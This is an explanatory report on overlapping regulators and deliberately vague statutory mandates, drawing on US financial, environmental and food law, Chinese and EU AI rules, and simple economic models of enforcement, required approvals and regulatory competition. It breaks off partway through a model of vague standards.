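# Overlapping AI regulators and deliberately ambiguous mandates: evidence from finance, the environment and food safety

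## What are shared jurisdiction and ambiguous mandates?

Shared jurisdiction exists where two or more public authorities have power over the same conduct, firm or product. An ambiguous mandate gives an authority tasks and powers whose scope or key terms people can reasonably read in more than one way. In the United States, banks, food companies and factories that discharge waste into rivers have for decades answered to several regulators, under laws that rely on words such as "unfair" or "reasonable". Lawmakers are now dividing the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way, often using terms such as "reasonable care" without defining them.

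### Agencies and their mandates

An agency is a public body, other than a legislature or a court, that carries out the law in some field. The American *Administrative Procedure Act* defines it as "each authority of the Government of the United States", excluding Congress, the courts and a few others. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration are both agencies in this sense. Elsewhere, people say "regulator" or "authority".

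An agency's mandate consists of the tasks and powers that legislation gives it. Agencies have no other powers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's description of them as "creatures of statute". According to a plain-language account from Ohio State University, an "organic" statute creates an agency, and an "enabling" statute gives an existing agency new powers. The Clean Water Act is an enabling statute under which the EPA sets wastewater standards for industries and runs permit programmes for discharges.

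The Congressional Research Service reports the Justice Department's view that a President may not transfer a bureau's statutory duties to another department without an act of Congress. An awkward division of duties can therefore outlast the reasons for it. But the President does set priorities and exercise discretion over enforcement, so an agency can easily neglect a mandate it still holds, and firms can face very different enforcement after an election even though the law has not changed.

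Agencies act on firms in four main ways. They write regulations, usually by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then issuing a final text, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes. (American law calls these regulations "rules", a word lawyers also use in a narrower sense, in contrast to "standards".) They grant or refuse licences, which under the Administrative Procedure Act include permits, certificates and charters. They inspect firms. They also penalise firms by fining them, seizing property, or suspending or revoking a licence, which can be worse for a bank than any fine.

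Two agencies can work on the same subject without sharing jurisdiction. Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, separate an agency's subject from its function, such as gathering information, setting standards or enforcing them. If one agency compiles statistics on small businesses and another sets standards for them, their powers do not overlap. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, cite workplace safety as a case where lawmakers split functions on purpose. One body writes the safety standards and inspects employers, and a separate commission hears the resulting cases so that the body accusing an employer does not also judge the case.

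### Two questions, four arrangements

Gersen's *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2013) sorts divisions of power between two agencies by whether each part of the field belongs to one agency alone (exclusivity) and whether every part belongs to some agency (completeness). Together, these criteria give four arrangements.

A hypothetical example shows how shared jurisdiction and ambiguous mandates differ. A company sells lenders an AI tool that screens loan applicants. A legislator might worry about whether the tool's scores predict repayment well enough to keep a bank solvent, whether rejected applicants learn the true reasons, and what the company does with applicants' data. The legislator has a banking agency and a consumer agency to work with.

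| Arrangement | Accuracy of the scores | Reasons for rejection | Vendor's use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive and complete | Banking agency | Consumer agency | Consumer agency |
| Exclusive and incomplete | Banking agency | Consumer agency | No agency |
| Non-exclusive and complete | Banking agency | Both agencies | Consumer agency |
| Non-exclusive and incomplete | Banking agency | Both agencies | No agency |

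In the table, "both agencies" marks shared jurisdiction and "no agency" marks a gap, meaning conduct that no authority clearly has power over. One law can produce both, as in the bottom row. Freeman and Rossi report that critics said American financial regulation had both problems before 2010, because several federal regulators might oversee a single product while none oversaw some nonbank institutions.

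Even in the top row, agencies' decisions can conflict. The banking agency might press for the most accurate model available and the consumer agency for one simple enough to explain. Each would be acting well within its own powers, and the lender would have to satisfy both. Gersen treats this as the coordination problem in the strict sense, where agencies have clear and exclusive authority but make conflicting decisions. Fragmentation is the broader term for dividing one policy problem among several authorities, whether or not their powers overlap. Freeman and Rossi quote President Obama's example of salmon, which the Interior Department oversaw in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water.

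Real statutes seldom use only one of the four arrangements. Gersen finds most, if not all, of them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rebuilt American financial regulation after the financial crisis. He cautions that it will usually be unclear, too, whether a gap exists and how large it is. A gap may go unnoticed until a case arises.

### Three ways in which shared power works

If both agencies have power over the reasons for rejection, the risk they pose to the lender depends on how that power works.

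Sometimes more than one agency may enforce the same rules. Under parts of Dodd-Frank, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, may each enforce regulations that the other wrote. An offender then has to escape two agencies, but Gersen explains why this may not increase enforcement. Cases take money and staff, so an agency that would bring a case if it were alone may hold back in the hope that the other will bring it. If both hold back, nobody brings the case. The opposite problem is that both agencies may pursue the same offender. In 1948 the Supreme Court allowed two agencies to proceed against one party for the same offence at the same time. The choice of enforcer can also change the penalty. In antitrust, as Freeman and Rossi point out, the Justice Department can seek criminal penalties,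 while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tends to seek orders about future conduct.

In other cases, every authority must approve. A power line across federal land may need the consent of many regulators and land managers, and any one of them can block it. An agency can therefore stop a firm by doing nothing, whereas its inaction would leave the firm alone if either agency could enforce the rules independently. Requiring every agency's approval risks delays and vetoes, and in effect lets the most cautious agency set the terms for everyone.

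Agencies also share jurisdiction when a firm can choose which of them regulates it. An American bank can operate under a federal or state charter, and the choice largely determines its main supervisor. Jurisdiction is shared because the bank had this choice and remains free to switch, even though its current supervisor may appear to have exclusive power. An agency that wants to be strict therefore has to consider that the firms it regulates may leave.

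These problems call for different remedies. An agreement on which agency takes the lead would keep the lender from being fined twice, but it would not stop a lender from changing its charter. Some arrangements are hybrids. Dodd-Frank, for example, allows a council made up largely of the heads of financial agencies to require another agency to take enforcement action against certain firms that run payment, clearing and settlement systems. Gersen objects that letting one agency dictate another's actions makes it less clear who is responsible for what.

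### Rules and standards

A mandate can be vague whether or not regulators share it. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses driving to explain the usual distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because one fact decides whether a driver has broken it and the driver can know the answer in advance. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard, and somebody has to judge afterwards whether the speed suited the driving conditions.

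Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before people act (a rule) or after (a standard). Rules typically cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so people should follow the law more closely where they can find out cheaply what a rule requires. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to put a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law permits disposal "where reasonable", the firm will probably have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of the alternatives to predict whether the plan is legal.

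Standards suit disputes that come up rarely or vary a lot in their facts, and they cope better than rules with changing technology. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting a safety device has to be amended once the device becomes cheap enough to be worth fitting, whereas a law that requires "cost-justified" safety devices already covers it.

Korobkin's main point, though, is that rules and standards are the ends of a spectrum and that laws move along it. Suppose a landlord must provide "habitable" flats, and a court holds that a flat without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat that as settled, the habitability standard now includes a rule about heating. Rules can also become standards, which is less obvious and matters more for enforcement. When officials enforce a rule rarely or at random, it has become a standard in practice, because nobody can tell from its wording,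 however precise, what will happen.

### Vague terms and unclear boundaries

"Unfair" is an example of a vague term. American law forbids unfair acts or practices in commerce and leaves the FTC to identify them, subject to review by the courts. In a policy statement, the FTC (1980) conceded that the term's meaning was not immediately obvious and that the uncertainty had troubled some businesses. It then narrowed the term by saying that an injury to consumers would count as unfair only if it was substantial, if benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it, and if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Congress later put these tests into the statute. They make "unfair" somewhat more like a rule, because firms know what the FTC will consider, although they still don't know what it will decide.

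That was an argument about what the law forbids. An unclear boundary raises the question of which agency may act at all. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the CFTC went to federal court against each other over such a question, and the Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* uses their dispute as its example. Gersen separates the two kinds of conflict, and the loan tool shows why. Whether an unexplained rejection is "unfair" depends on the meaning of a vague term. But even a careful definition of "unfair" would not settle the boundary question of whether a power over "lenders" extends to the company that wrote the software.

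How an agency uses a vague mandate can depend on whether other agencies cover the same subject. The term "unfair" was broad enough to let the FTC regulate the disclosure of aerosol propellants, but the agency turned down a petition to do so because other bodies, with more suitable expertise or jurisdiction, were already studying the subject.

### What would show that ambiguity was deliberate?

Ambiguity is deliberate when lawmakers or officials knew of it and chose to leave it in place. Vague wording alone is not proof of this, since the drafters may have missed the problem. American courts long presumed that an ambiguous statute gave the agency the power to interpret it. In *Reclaiming the Legal Fiction of Congressional Delegation*, Bressman notes that critics replied that Congress was unlikely to have thought about the question.

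Overlap can also be accidental. Freeman and Rossi describe successive Congresses adding powers to existing assignments until nobody would vote for the result again. Court rulings can also create overlap. In 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, which created a potential overlap between the EPA's power over vehicle emissions and another agency's power over fuel economy.

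The best evidence that Congress left a term vague on purpose is a record from the time, and one exists for "unfair". The 1914 conference report on the bill, in which negotiators from both houses explained the final text, said that if Congress tried to define the forbidden practices "it would undertake an endless task". The negotiators had considered a definition and gave a reason for rejecting it. The report is stronger evidence than the FTC's remark that the statute was "deliberately framed in general terms", which came 66 years later from an agency with an interest in broad powers. However, the report concerned only "unfair methods of competition", and Congress did not add unfair "acts or practices" until 1938.

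A draft definition that a committee struck out, or a defeated amendment, would be good evidence that a mandate was left ambiguous on purpose. Overlapping powers are more likely to be deliberate when the statute says how to handle conflicts between agencies. Dodd-Frank, for example, lets the SEC and the CFTC challenge certain of each other's regulations in court and directs judges to defer to neither agency, which makes little sense unless its drafters expected the two to disagree. A legislature's silence after complaints about an ambiguous term is much weaker evidence, because legislators may like the term as it stands or may be unable to agree on another.

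### Consistency, arbitrage and crackdowns

Shared jurisdiction and ambiguous mandates may have many effects, of which three bear most directly on the firms and people under them.

Enforcement consistency means that similar cases get similar treatment, whichever authority or official handles them. Enforcement is inconsistent if the banking agency fines one lender for unexplained rejections and the consumer agency sends an identical lender a mild letter. Consistency is hard to measure because agencies often deal with different sorts of firm, so a gap between their average fines may come from differences between the firms. A fair comparison needs the same firm, or very similar ones, under both agencies.

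Regulatory arbitrage is arranging a business so that it falls under the more lenient authority or rule. For example, a lender might change its charter to escape a demanding supervisor. Changing charter in order to expand into new states is not arbitrage, even if the new supervisor is more lenient, so a count of charter changes does not show how many were arbitrage.

A discretionary crackdown is a sudden rise in enforcement under existing but little-used powers. The term excludes increases that follow a new statute or merely follow a rise in offences. Presidents can prompt increases in enforcement. *Presidential Administration Via Criminal Enforcement* (2026) cites President Biden's crackdowns on environmental and corporate crime and President Obama's encouragement of criminal prosecutions over workplace safety. Each counts as a discretionary crackdown only if earlier administrations had made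 little use of the same powers.

An agency can also do this unprompted, and a standard makes it easier. A 2003 speech published by the FTC describes how the Commission began in the 1970s to use its unfairness power against what it saw as violations of "public policy", which alarmed Congress. The speaker considered this a misuse of the power, though others might disagree. The statute had banned unfair acts or practices since 1938, so a firm that read only the law would have had no warning of the change.

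## Why do lawmakers share out power and leave the terms vague?

*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* examined significant federal laws from 1947 to 2016 and found that more than 99% of them left some decisions to agencies. In practice, then, Congress chooses how many agencies to empower and how closely to instruct them.

Lawmakers may have several motives at once. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, lists some, including winning credit, avoiding blame, securing benefits for constituents, stopping a later legislature from undoing a policy, and serving the public. Two legislators can vote for the same vague clause for different reasons, so the text of a law rarely shows which explanation is right.

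### What drafters report

The most direct evidence on vague terms comes from the people who write them. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staff who draft legislation the same 171 questions over five months in 2011 and 2012. The staff came from both parties, both chambers and 26 committees. Gluck and Bressman chose staff because members of Congress do not draft legislation themselves.

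| Reason why statutes contain ambiguities | Staff who agreed |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | 99% |
| Complexity of the issue | 93% |
| Lack of time | 92% |
| Wish to leave decisions to an agency | 91% |
| Not knowing the best answer | 77% |

These figures do not rank the causes by importance. Staff could agree with every reason, and most plainly agreed with several. A staffer who had seen one term left vague for lack of time and fifty for lack of agreement would count once under each reason. The survey does show that drafters often know that their own bills are ambiguous.

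It also casts doubt on the idea that staff left terms vague because courts would defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Courts still did so at the time under the *Chevron* doctrine, which 82% of the staff knew by name. About 45% agreed that deference allowed them to leave terms open, but many objected to the idea that this was their reason. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024. If the staff were right about their own motives, Congress will keep writing vague terms, and courts will have more say over what they mean.

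### Compromise

Almost all the staff cited the need for consensus. Two factions that cannot agree on how to define a word may still agree to use it undefined.

Joseph Grundfest and Adam Pritchard argued in a 2002 article, *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders*, that when a provision credibly supports opposite readings, legislators on both sides can tell their supporters that they won for as long as the courts disagree. Their main example is a 1995 law on shareholder lawsuits, which required plaintiffs to set out facts that gave rise to a "strong inference" of a guilty state of mind. Appeals courts disagreed about how much that required, and the Supreme Court did not settle the question until 2007.

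Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* describes legislators who adopt a contested provision while disagreeing about what it means, and others who never think about the cases it leaves open. When this happens, there may be no original meaning for a judge to find.

Compromise can also explain why two agencies are given the same job. Freeman and Rossi illustrate this with a model in which the House, the Senate and the President bargain over vehicle emissions. All three care about reducing pollution and protecting established manufacturers, but in different proportions. They would not agree to give the EPA sole charge, because they expect it to set standards too strict for them. Only the Senate would accept giving sole charge to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is more concerned with the industry. If both agencies have power, all three lawmakers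 can expect a result somewhere in between, which they prefer to having no law. They can therefore pass a law without agreeing on the standard itself. Freeman and Rossi caution that the agencies may not produce the result the lawmakers hoped for.

Disagreement does not always lead to vagueness, though. One of Gluck and Bressman's respondents said political sensitivity pushed Congress towards "more specificity", and another said they could draft less precisely when there was more consensus. That makes sense if a faction distrusts the agency that will apply the law and so wants its concessions in writing.

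### Expertise, time and staff

Reliance on agencies' expertise explains vagueness about details much better than vagueness about major policy questions. In the survey, 99% of staff said drafters intended agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation, and 93% said the same of matters within an agency's expertise. Only 28% said it of major policy questions, though staff admitted that they could not always settle these themselves. "Sometimes you have to punt," one said. A term such as "reasonable care" is hard to classify, because it looks like a detail but may decide most of what a firm owes to the public.

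Drafters' trust in an agency also affects how specifically they write. One respondent recalled that the drafters of a 2008 consumer product safety law wrote very specifically because they knew of the responsible agency's problems.

Some legislatures have little choice but to delegate. Boushey and McGrath (2016) contrast governments in which both branches are highly professional, such as the federal government and California's, with most American states, where a "citizen" legislature works alongside a fully professional executive. Congress can delegate selectively and keep control of policy. Delegation is more of a necessity for a citizen legislature, and vague wording in its laws may reflect only a shortage of staff.

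The political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan tested when legislatures write detailed laws. They compared state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, because every state had to legislate on the same subject. Farhang (2021) reports in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* that Huber and Shipan measured detail by counting words and found that laws were more detailed under divided government, when opposing parties control the legislature and the executive. A legislature that expects a hostile executive to apply the law has good reason to spell out what it wants.

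Word counts are informative but crude, since a long law can still leave its central term undefined. Farhang gives the example of a 1949 law that required overtime pay of at least one and a half times an employee's "regular rate". The requirement took six lines, and Congress used another 144 to define "regular rate" and list exemptions. Congress can therefore define a vague term precisely when it cares enough to.

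### Avoiding blame

Freeman and Rossi point out that when several agencies share responsibility, members of Congress can take credit for the decisions their constituents like and blame the agencies they do not oversee for the rest. Vague terms can also help lawmakers avoid blame, because the agency has to announce the unpopular definition.

The idea that lawmakers use vague terms to avoid blame is plausible but hard to test. Gluck and Bressman's respondents conveyed a sense of duty to decide major questions themselves, which counts somewhat against it. However, staff have an obvious reason to describe their employers' motives kindly, and it is easier to admit that an issue was complex than that lawmakers wanted somebody else to take the blame. Compromise and blame avoidance also produce much the same text. Better evidence would be a term that lawmakers left undefined even though a majority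 had already agreed on a definition.

### Rival agencies and protective committees

Lawmakers may also want agencies to check each other. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling regulator failing to enforce its safety standards and a Coast Guard inspection catching the problem on a rig. A second agency thus insures against the first one's failures. It can also alert Congress to them, and it makes lobbying more expensive for an industry that hopes to win over its regulator.

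All this assumes that agencies want to use their powers, since two reluctant agencies would do little to check each other. Gersen finds only mixed support for the common belief that agencies try to expand. The EPA insisted that it had no power over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2007, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco.

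A less high-minded explanation is that each congressional committee oversees certain agencies and gains influence when those agencies gain power. During negotiations over a climate bill in 2009, the chair of the House Agriculture Committee, Collin Peterson, insisted that the Department of Agriculture, not the EPA, should certify farmers' emission reductions. One of Gluck and Bressman's respondents said that the agency under the drafting committee's jurisdiction takes the lead even when it is not "the best choice". If several committees work on a bill and each holds out for its own agency, the agencies end up sharing jurisdiction in a way that nobody designed as a whole.

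When Gluck and Bressman asked what overlapping duties signalled about which agency should interpret a law, only 12 of the 137 staff mentioned committees. These 12 raised the subject unprompted, so the figure probably understates how many would have agreed if asked. Another 46 pointed to special wording. Insiders take "in consultation with" to mean that one agency leads, and "jointly" to mean that the agencies share the power to interpret. Gluck and Bressman found at least 125 statutes that use such phrases, so Congress clearly knows about much of the overlap it creates. But drafters may not know how the arrangement will work. One asked, "If you say 'Just do it jointly,' how does that work?"

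### Divided government

The explanations so far concern bargains inside Congress. In *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, Farhang and Yaver (2016) looked at its conflict with the President. They argued that Congress will split up the power to carry out a law when the President is from the other party, because a President finds it harder to steer many bodies than one.

Farhang and Yaver tested this on significant regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008. For each law, they counted the people and bodies with power to carry out its core functions, the federal agencies among them, and the instances in which several had authority to do the same job under the same provision. They combined the three counts into an index of fragmentation. The average law gave power to almost three agencies. Fragmentation rose steeply over the period and was clearly higher under divided government,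 even after statistical controls. It was also higher when the majority was unsure of keeping its position, which fits the theory, since a coalition that may soon lose power has more to fear from whoever runs the agencies next.

*All Their Eggs in One Basket?* (2018) challenges this with two examples. In 1948, under divided government, Congress passed a tax law over President Truman's veto and gave the Treasury sole responsibility for it. In 2006, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, Congress divided responsibility for a budget law among thirteen agencies. The study attributes the difference to ideological distance between the House and the Senate. Across 386 major laws from 1947 to 2012, the predicted number of agencies per law rose from 3.96 when this distance was small to 6.31 when it was large. After the study controlled for this distance and other factors, unified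 government made no statistically significant difference in the main model, and only a weak one in a variant.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. *All Their Eggs in One Basket?* counted agencies in laws of every kind, including tax and budget laws, but thirteen agencies with separate tasks do not share jurisdiction. It also controlled for the length of each law. If divided government produces longer laws, and longer laws name more agencies, this control would hide part of the effect Farhang and Yaver were looking for. The central result of *All Their Eggs in One Basket?* is also somewhat fragile. In an appendix version that allows for differences between decades but not between policy areas, the link meets only the loosest of the paper's three standards for statistical significance.

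Both studies drew on a list of important laws. Shaffer (2020), in *Power in Text*, warns that this creates a selection problem, because minor laws may be quite different. Minor amendments are also a likely place for overlaps to build up unnoticed.

Huber and Shipan's work and Farhang and Yaver's findings together suggest that shared jurisdiction and vague terms can have opposite causes. A legislature that distrusts the executive tends to write more detailed laws and involve more bodies. Vague terms are more likely where legislators disagree among themselves, trust the agency or lack the means to be more precise. A law that is both vague and divided among many agencies may therefore need more than one explanation.

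### Accident

Some ambiguity is unintended. The Supreme Court has had to consider the meaning of "charge", "percentile" and "student" in different statutes, and Gluck and Bressman doubt that drafters could often predict which words would cause trouble. In the second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck report that staffing, committee structure and procedure shaped the details of drafting more than judges' rules of interpretation did. Several committees may write different parts of one statute and use the same word in different senses.

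Accidental overlaps are no easier to remove than planned ones. Freeman and Rossi expect committees to be reluctant to give up oversight, agencies to defend their budgets, and the groups that benefit to lobby for both. So an overlap that has lasted for decades may have begun by mistake. An accidental overlap can also become deliberate if lawmakers discover it and decide to keep it.

### Vague AI rules in China

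China's governing party faces no electoral opposition, so rivalry between parties cannot explain vague rules there, although ministries may still have to bargain. Lucero (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, argues that the vagueness benefits the central government. China's 2017 national AI plan set targets for "core" and "related" AI industries without making clear how they differed. Lucero also doubts that a law requiring AI to be "ethical" means any more than one requiring people to be "good". Because "AI" has no settled meaning, a government that claims authority over it can extend that claim to almost anything, which Lucero calls strategic ambiguity.

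Lucero also thinks the strategy may backfire in the long run. Officials need to know who is responsible for what, and growing ambiguity makes it harder for them to share information and divide up tasks. Lucero calls this institutional decay, in which strategic ambiguity becomes chaotic. Lucero gave this warning before China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022.

Those rules made companies file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Some commentators saw this as an attempt to seize trade secrets or manage the algorithms directly. An article from CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, disputes this, noting that many of the answers were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters. It suggests that broad wording lets the authorities pursue only the clearest abuses, when and where they choose.

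The same article gives a more innocent reason for the wording. Regulators know they lack technical expertise and that the technology changes quickly, so they avoid specific requirements they might get wrong. Engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly complained that officials struggled to understand even basic information about the company's systems.

Lack of knowledge and a wish for discretion can go together, since officials who do not yet know what to forbid have good reason to want discretion later. If ignorance is the main cause of the vague wording, the rules should become more specific as officials learn about the technology, which CSET thinks may happen. Officials who mainly want discretion will keep the wording broad even then.

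This is not unique to China. CSET points to a draft of the European Union's AI Act that required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Hardly any developer of a large system could have complied, so regulators would have had to choose whom to pursue. The requirement was strict, but it would have given officials about as much discretion as a vague one. The final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible", a vaguer standard that is easier to meet.

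### Can anyone prove intent, and does it matter?

Many legal scholars doubt that a legislature with hundreds of members has a single intention, and Manning (2015) argues that Gluck and Bressman's findings, although illuminating, do not overcome this doubt. The survey asked staff about drafting in general, so its finding that 91% see a wish to delegate behind some ambiguities does not explain why Congress left any particular word undefined. Explaining that requires a record from the time, such as the 1914 conference report on "unfair methods of competition".

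A firm trying to comply faces the same undefined word and the same two regulators whether lawmakers planned the arrangement or created it by accident. Farhang considers the overall policy effects of fragmentation difficult to assess, "probably intractably so", even where the motive seems clear.

The cause matters more when somebody tries to fix the problem. Freeman and Rossi expect Congress to resist coordination between agencies if committees divided the power to serve their constituents. If lawmakers were counting on the agencies to bargain, coordination may carry out the original deal, and if the overlap was an accident, Congress may welcome coordination. Vague terms probably follow a similar pattern. Legislators who each claim victory from an ambiguous word have a reason to block any definition, while those who left it open for lack of time or knowledge have much less to lose from one.

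## How should shared power and vague terms change behaviour, in theory?

Agencies and firms will respond to the incentives that shared power and vague terms create, whatever lawmakers intended. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have built simple models of those responses. The models leave out most of what makes real agencies complicated, but they are useful because they make their assumptions explicit, and changing one assumption can reverse a conclusion.

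### When either agency can act alone

The usual argument for a second inspector is that they will catch some of the violations the first one misses. Suppose each inspector catches 60% of violations, and their misses are unrelated. Both would then miss 16% of violations (0.4 × 0.4), so together they would catch 84%. Five such inspectors would catch about 99%.

In practice, inspectors' misses are often correlated. If two inspectors rely on the same company reports, they will tend to overlook the same violations, and the second may add almost nothing. The arithmetic also assumes that each inspector works as hard alongside another as alone.

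Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, drops that second assumption. Several people guard a system, each chooses how much effort to make, and all suffer the same punishment if an error gets through. An extra guard makes an error less likely to get through, so the others make less effort. The system still becomes safer if each further halving of a guard's miss rate takes more effort than the last. If every halving takes the same effort, the drop in effort exactly offsets the extra guard. For example, if a lone guard who caught 84% of errors gains a colleague, each then catches 60%, and together they still catch 84%. If each halving takes less effort than the last, the larger team misses more. Cheng was formalising Sagan's doubt about whether more guards make nuclear sites more secure.

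Agencies may also hold back from a violation they already know about, which is the free-riding that Gersen warned of. Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* agencies values having the case brought at *V*, whichever of them brings it. Bringing it costs *c*, which is less than *V*, so a single agency always acts. If several similar agencies decide at the same time, with no agreed division of labour, each will act only some of the time. In equilibrium, the cost of acting equals *V* multiplied by the chance that all the others hold back, so nobody acts with probability (c/V)^(n/(n−1)).

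If the cost is 40% of the value, nobody acts in 16% of cases with two agencies and 32% with five.

| Number of agencies | Violations caught if each independently catches 60% | Cases brought if each would rather another agency paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% |

The figure for two agencies is 84% in both columns. Adding the second agency raises it from 60% in one column and lowers it from 100% in the other. A second agency therefore helps most where violations are hard to find, and least where everyone knows about them and someone must pay for a lawsuit.

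The predictions in the more pessimistic column depend on the agencies not seeing what the others do. If the agencies decide in turn and can watch each other, the early ones will leave the case to the last, which will bring it because nobody else can. The case is still brought, though later. Naming a lead authority has a similar effect, since everyone knows who has to act.

The legal scholar William Buzbee's 2003 article *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* describes a wider version of the problem. Many governments and agencies have some power over a problem such as urban sprawl, but none has primary responsibility for it. A regulator that takes it on bears the expense and makes enemies, while each regulator that ignores it gets little of the blame. The public may think the law has a gap, even though several authorities had enough power to act. Giving power to one more authority would not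 help much, and might make things worse.

These models assume that the agencies want the law enforced. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, considers agencies that may not. A political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to give a task, and agencies with their own policy preferences decide what to do about it. Extra agencies can help the principal when their preferences differ from its own. They help less if even one agency's preferences are fairly close to the principal's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone. So the argument that a second agency protects against the first one's failures is strongest when neither agency's preferences are close to the legislature's.

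Ting also finds that a legislature may not need a second agency if it can take the job away from the first. Gersen describes a way to combine the two methods, in which Congress gives two agencies overlapping power, waits to see which develops expertise, and then gives that one sole authority. This works only if Congress can tell how hard each agency is trying, because both may slack off if it sees only results.

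### When every agency must approve

In *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), Buchanan and Yoon model required approvals by imagining a car park beside a village where one person issues green permits, another issues red ones, and every driver needs both.

Suppose the share of drivers who come equals 1 minus the total fee. A single owner who charges *f* takes in f × (1 − f), which is largest at a fee of 1/2. Half the drivers then come, and the owner takes in 1/4.

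Now suppose separate issuers control the red and green permits. If the red issuer charges 1/2, the green issuer does best by charging 1/4. But the red issuer would then prefer 3/8, and the two keep adjusting until each charges 1/3. Drivers pay 2/3 in total, and only a third of them come. The issuers' combined takings also fall, from 1/4 to 2/9. Each issuer ignores that a higher fee drives away people who would also have paid the other, much as if one monopolist sold left shoes and another sold right shoes.

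With *n* issuers, each charges 1/(n+1) and 1/(n+1) of drivers come. Five issuers would together charge 5/6 and leave the car park five-sixths empty.

In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) had applied the same reasoning to bribes. A business that needs permits from several corrupt officials acting separately pays more in total than it would if one person controlled all the bribes. Buchanan and Yoon give a legal example, in which an investor in Sardinia needed permits from several regional bodies, such as the tourist board and the wildlife agency, to build a seaside and hunting resort.

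Buchanan and Yoon concede that honest regulators are different. They may not want to maximise fees, and the law may let them refuse a permit only for good cause. But even then, needing several approvals lowers an applicant's chances. If five agencies each approve 90% of applications, and their reasons for refusal are unrelated, only 59% of applicants get through all five. An official with a mission may also be harder to bargain with than one who wants money. Two fee collectors could both gain by agreeing on a joint fee of 1/2, whereas an official determined to stop a project may refuse any compensation.

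Reducing activity can be beneficial. The single owner's fee is the right one for the car park because cars crowd each other, but a factory or a financial product may harm people who never use it. If each unit of activity did outsiders harm worth 2/3, the two separate fees would together deter exactly the right amount of activity, and the single owner's fee would be too low. Buchanan and Yoon accept that environmental authorities have stopped some harmful development as well as some that would have been worthwhile. The model therefore shows only that separate approvers deter more activity than a single approver would, which is a narrower claim than critics of red tape sometimes make. Whether they deter too much depends on how much harm the activity does.

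### When firms choose their regulator

Shleifer and Vishny found the opposite where several officials can each issue the same permit. An applicant who thinks one official's bribe is too high can go to another, so competition drives bribes towards zero. That is a good outcome for bribes, but bank supervisors who compete for banks may cut back on supervision itself.

In a simple example, two agencies supervise banks, and each bank pays its agency a fee that exceeds the cost of supervising it by 6. An agency's strictness can be at most 10, and banks move freely to the more lenient agency. For every point below 10, an agency expects blame equivalent to a loss of 2 for each bank it supervises, because more of them will fail.

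An agency without a rival stays at 10, since leniency would bring it blame and no extra banks. With two agencies, either can win all the other's banks by being slightly more lenient, and it gains from doing so as long as the surplus on the fee exceeds the blame. They stop at 7, where three points of leniency bring each agency 6 in blame, equal to the surplus. In general, strictness falls to 10 minus the surplus divided by the blame per point. If the surplus doubled to 12, the agencies would end up at 4.

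If the legislature paid both agencies a fixed budget instead, the surplus would be zero and neither would have a financial reason to undercut the other. They could still have other reasons to do so. *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres* (2024) models regulators in two countries who try to limit the cost of bank failures but also pursue growth, while banks decide where to locate. A legal duty to attract business can therefore give agencies a reason to undercut each other even without the fee.

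Holding agencies jointly responsible for bank failures can make them less strict. Suppose the public blames both agencies whenever any bank fails. An agency then can't avoid blame by letting a bank leave for a laxer rival. In this example, that removes the only restraint on undercutting, so each agency always gains by undercutting the other, and strictness falls to zero.

The calculation also assumes that banks want only leniency. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, sets out the more hopeful possibility that competition encourages useful innovation by regulators. A bank might pay more for examiners who understand its business, or choose a strict supervisor because depositors trust it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies are competing through leniency or useful innovation, partly because agencies need not compete through published rules. Weinberg (2002), in *Competition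 Among Bank Regulators*, builds a model around the examinations that supervisors use to monitor banks' risky investments. An agency can make these examinations more lenient without changing its regulations.

Competition between regulators can make standards too strict as well as too lax, depending on what the regulators care about and who bears the cost. Several countries require banks to have more capital (their own funding, which absorbs losses) than the internationally agreed Basel III rules do, which a simple race to the bottom cannot explain. In a model by Haufler and Maier (2017), banks differ in quality, and one country's tougher standard shifts risk onto foreign taxpayers and reduces lending across the whole market. Governments that give equal weight to bank profits, taxpayers and consumers then set higher standards when acting separately than they would if they coordinated.

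### When nobody knows what the standard requires

A vague term affects a firm's behaviour even if there is only one regulator. Suppose a firm pays a flat penalty of 60 if it takes less care than the law requires, and each unit of care costs it 1. If the law clearly requires 50 units, the firm takes exactly 50, because complying costs less than the penalty and extra care would gain it nothing.

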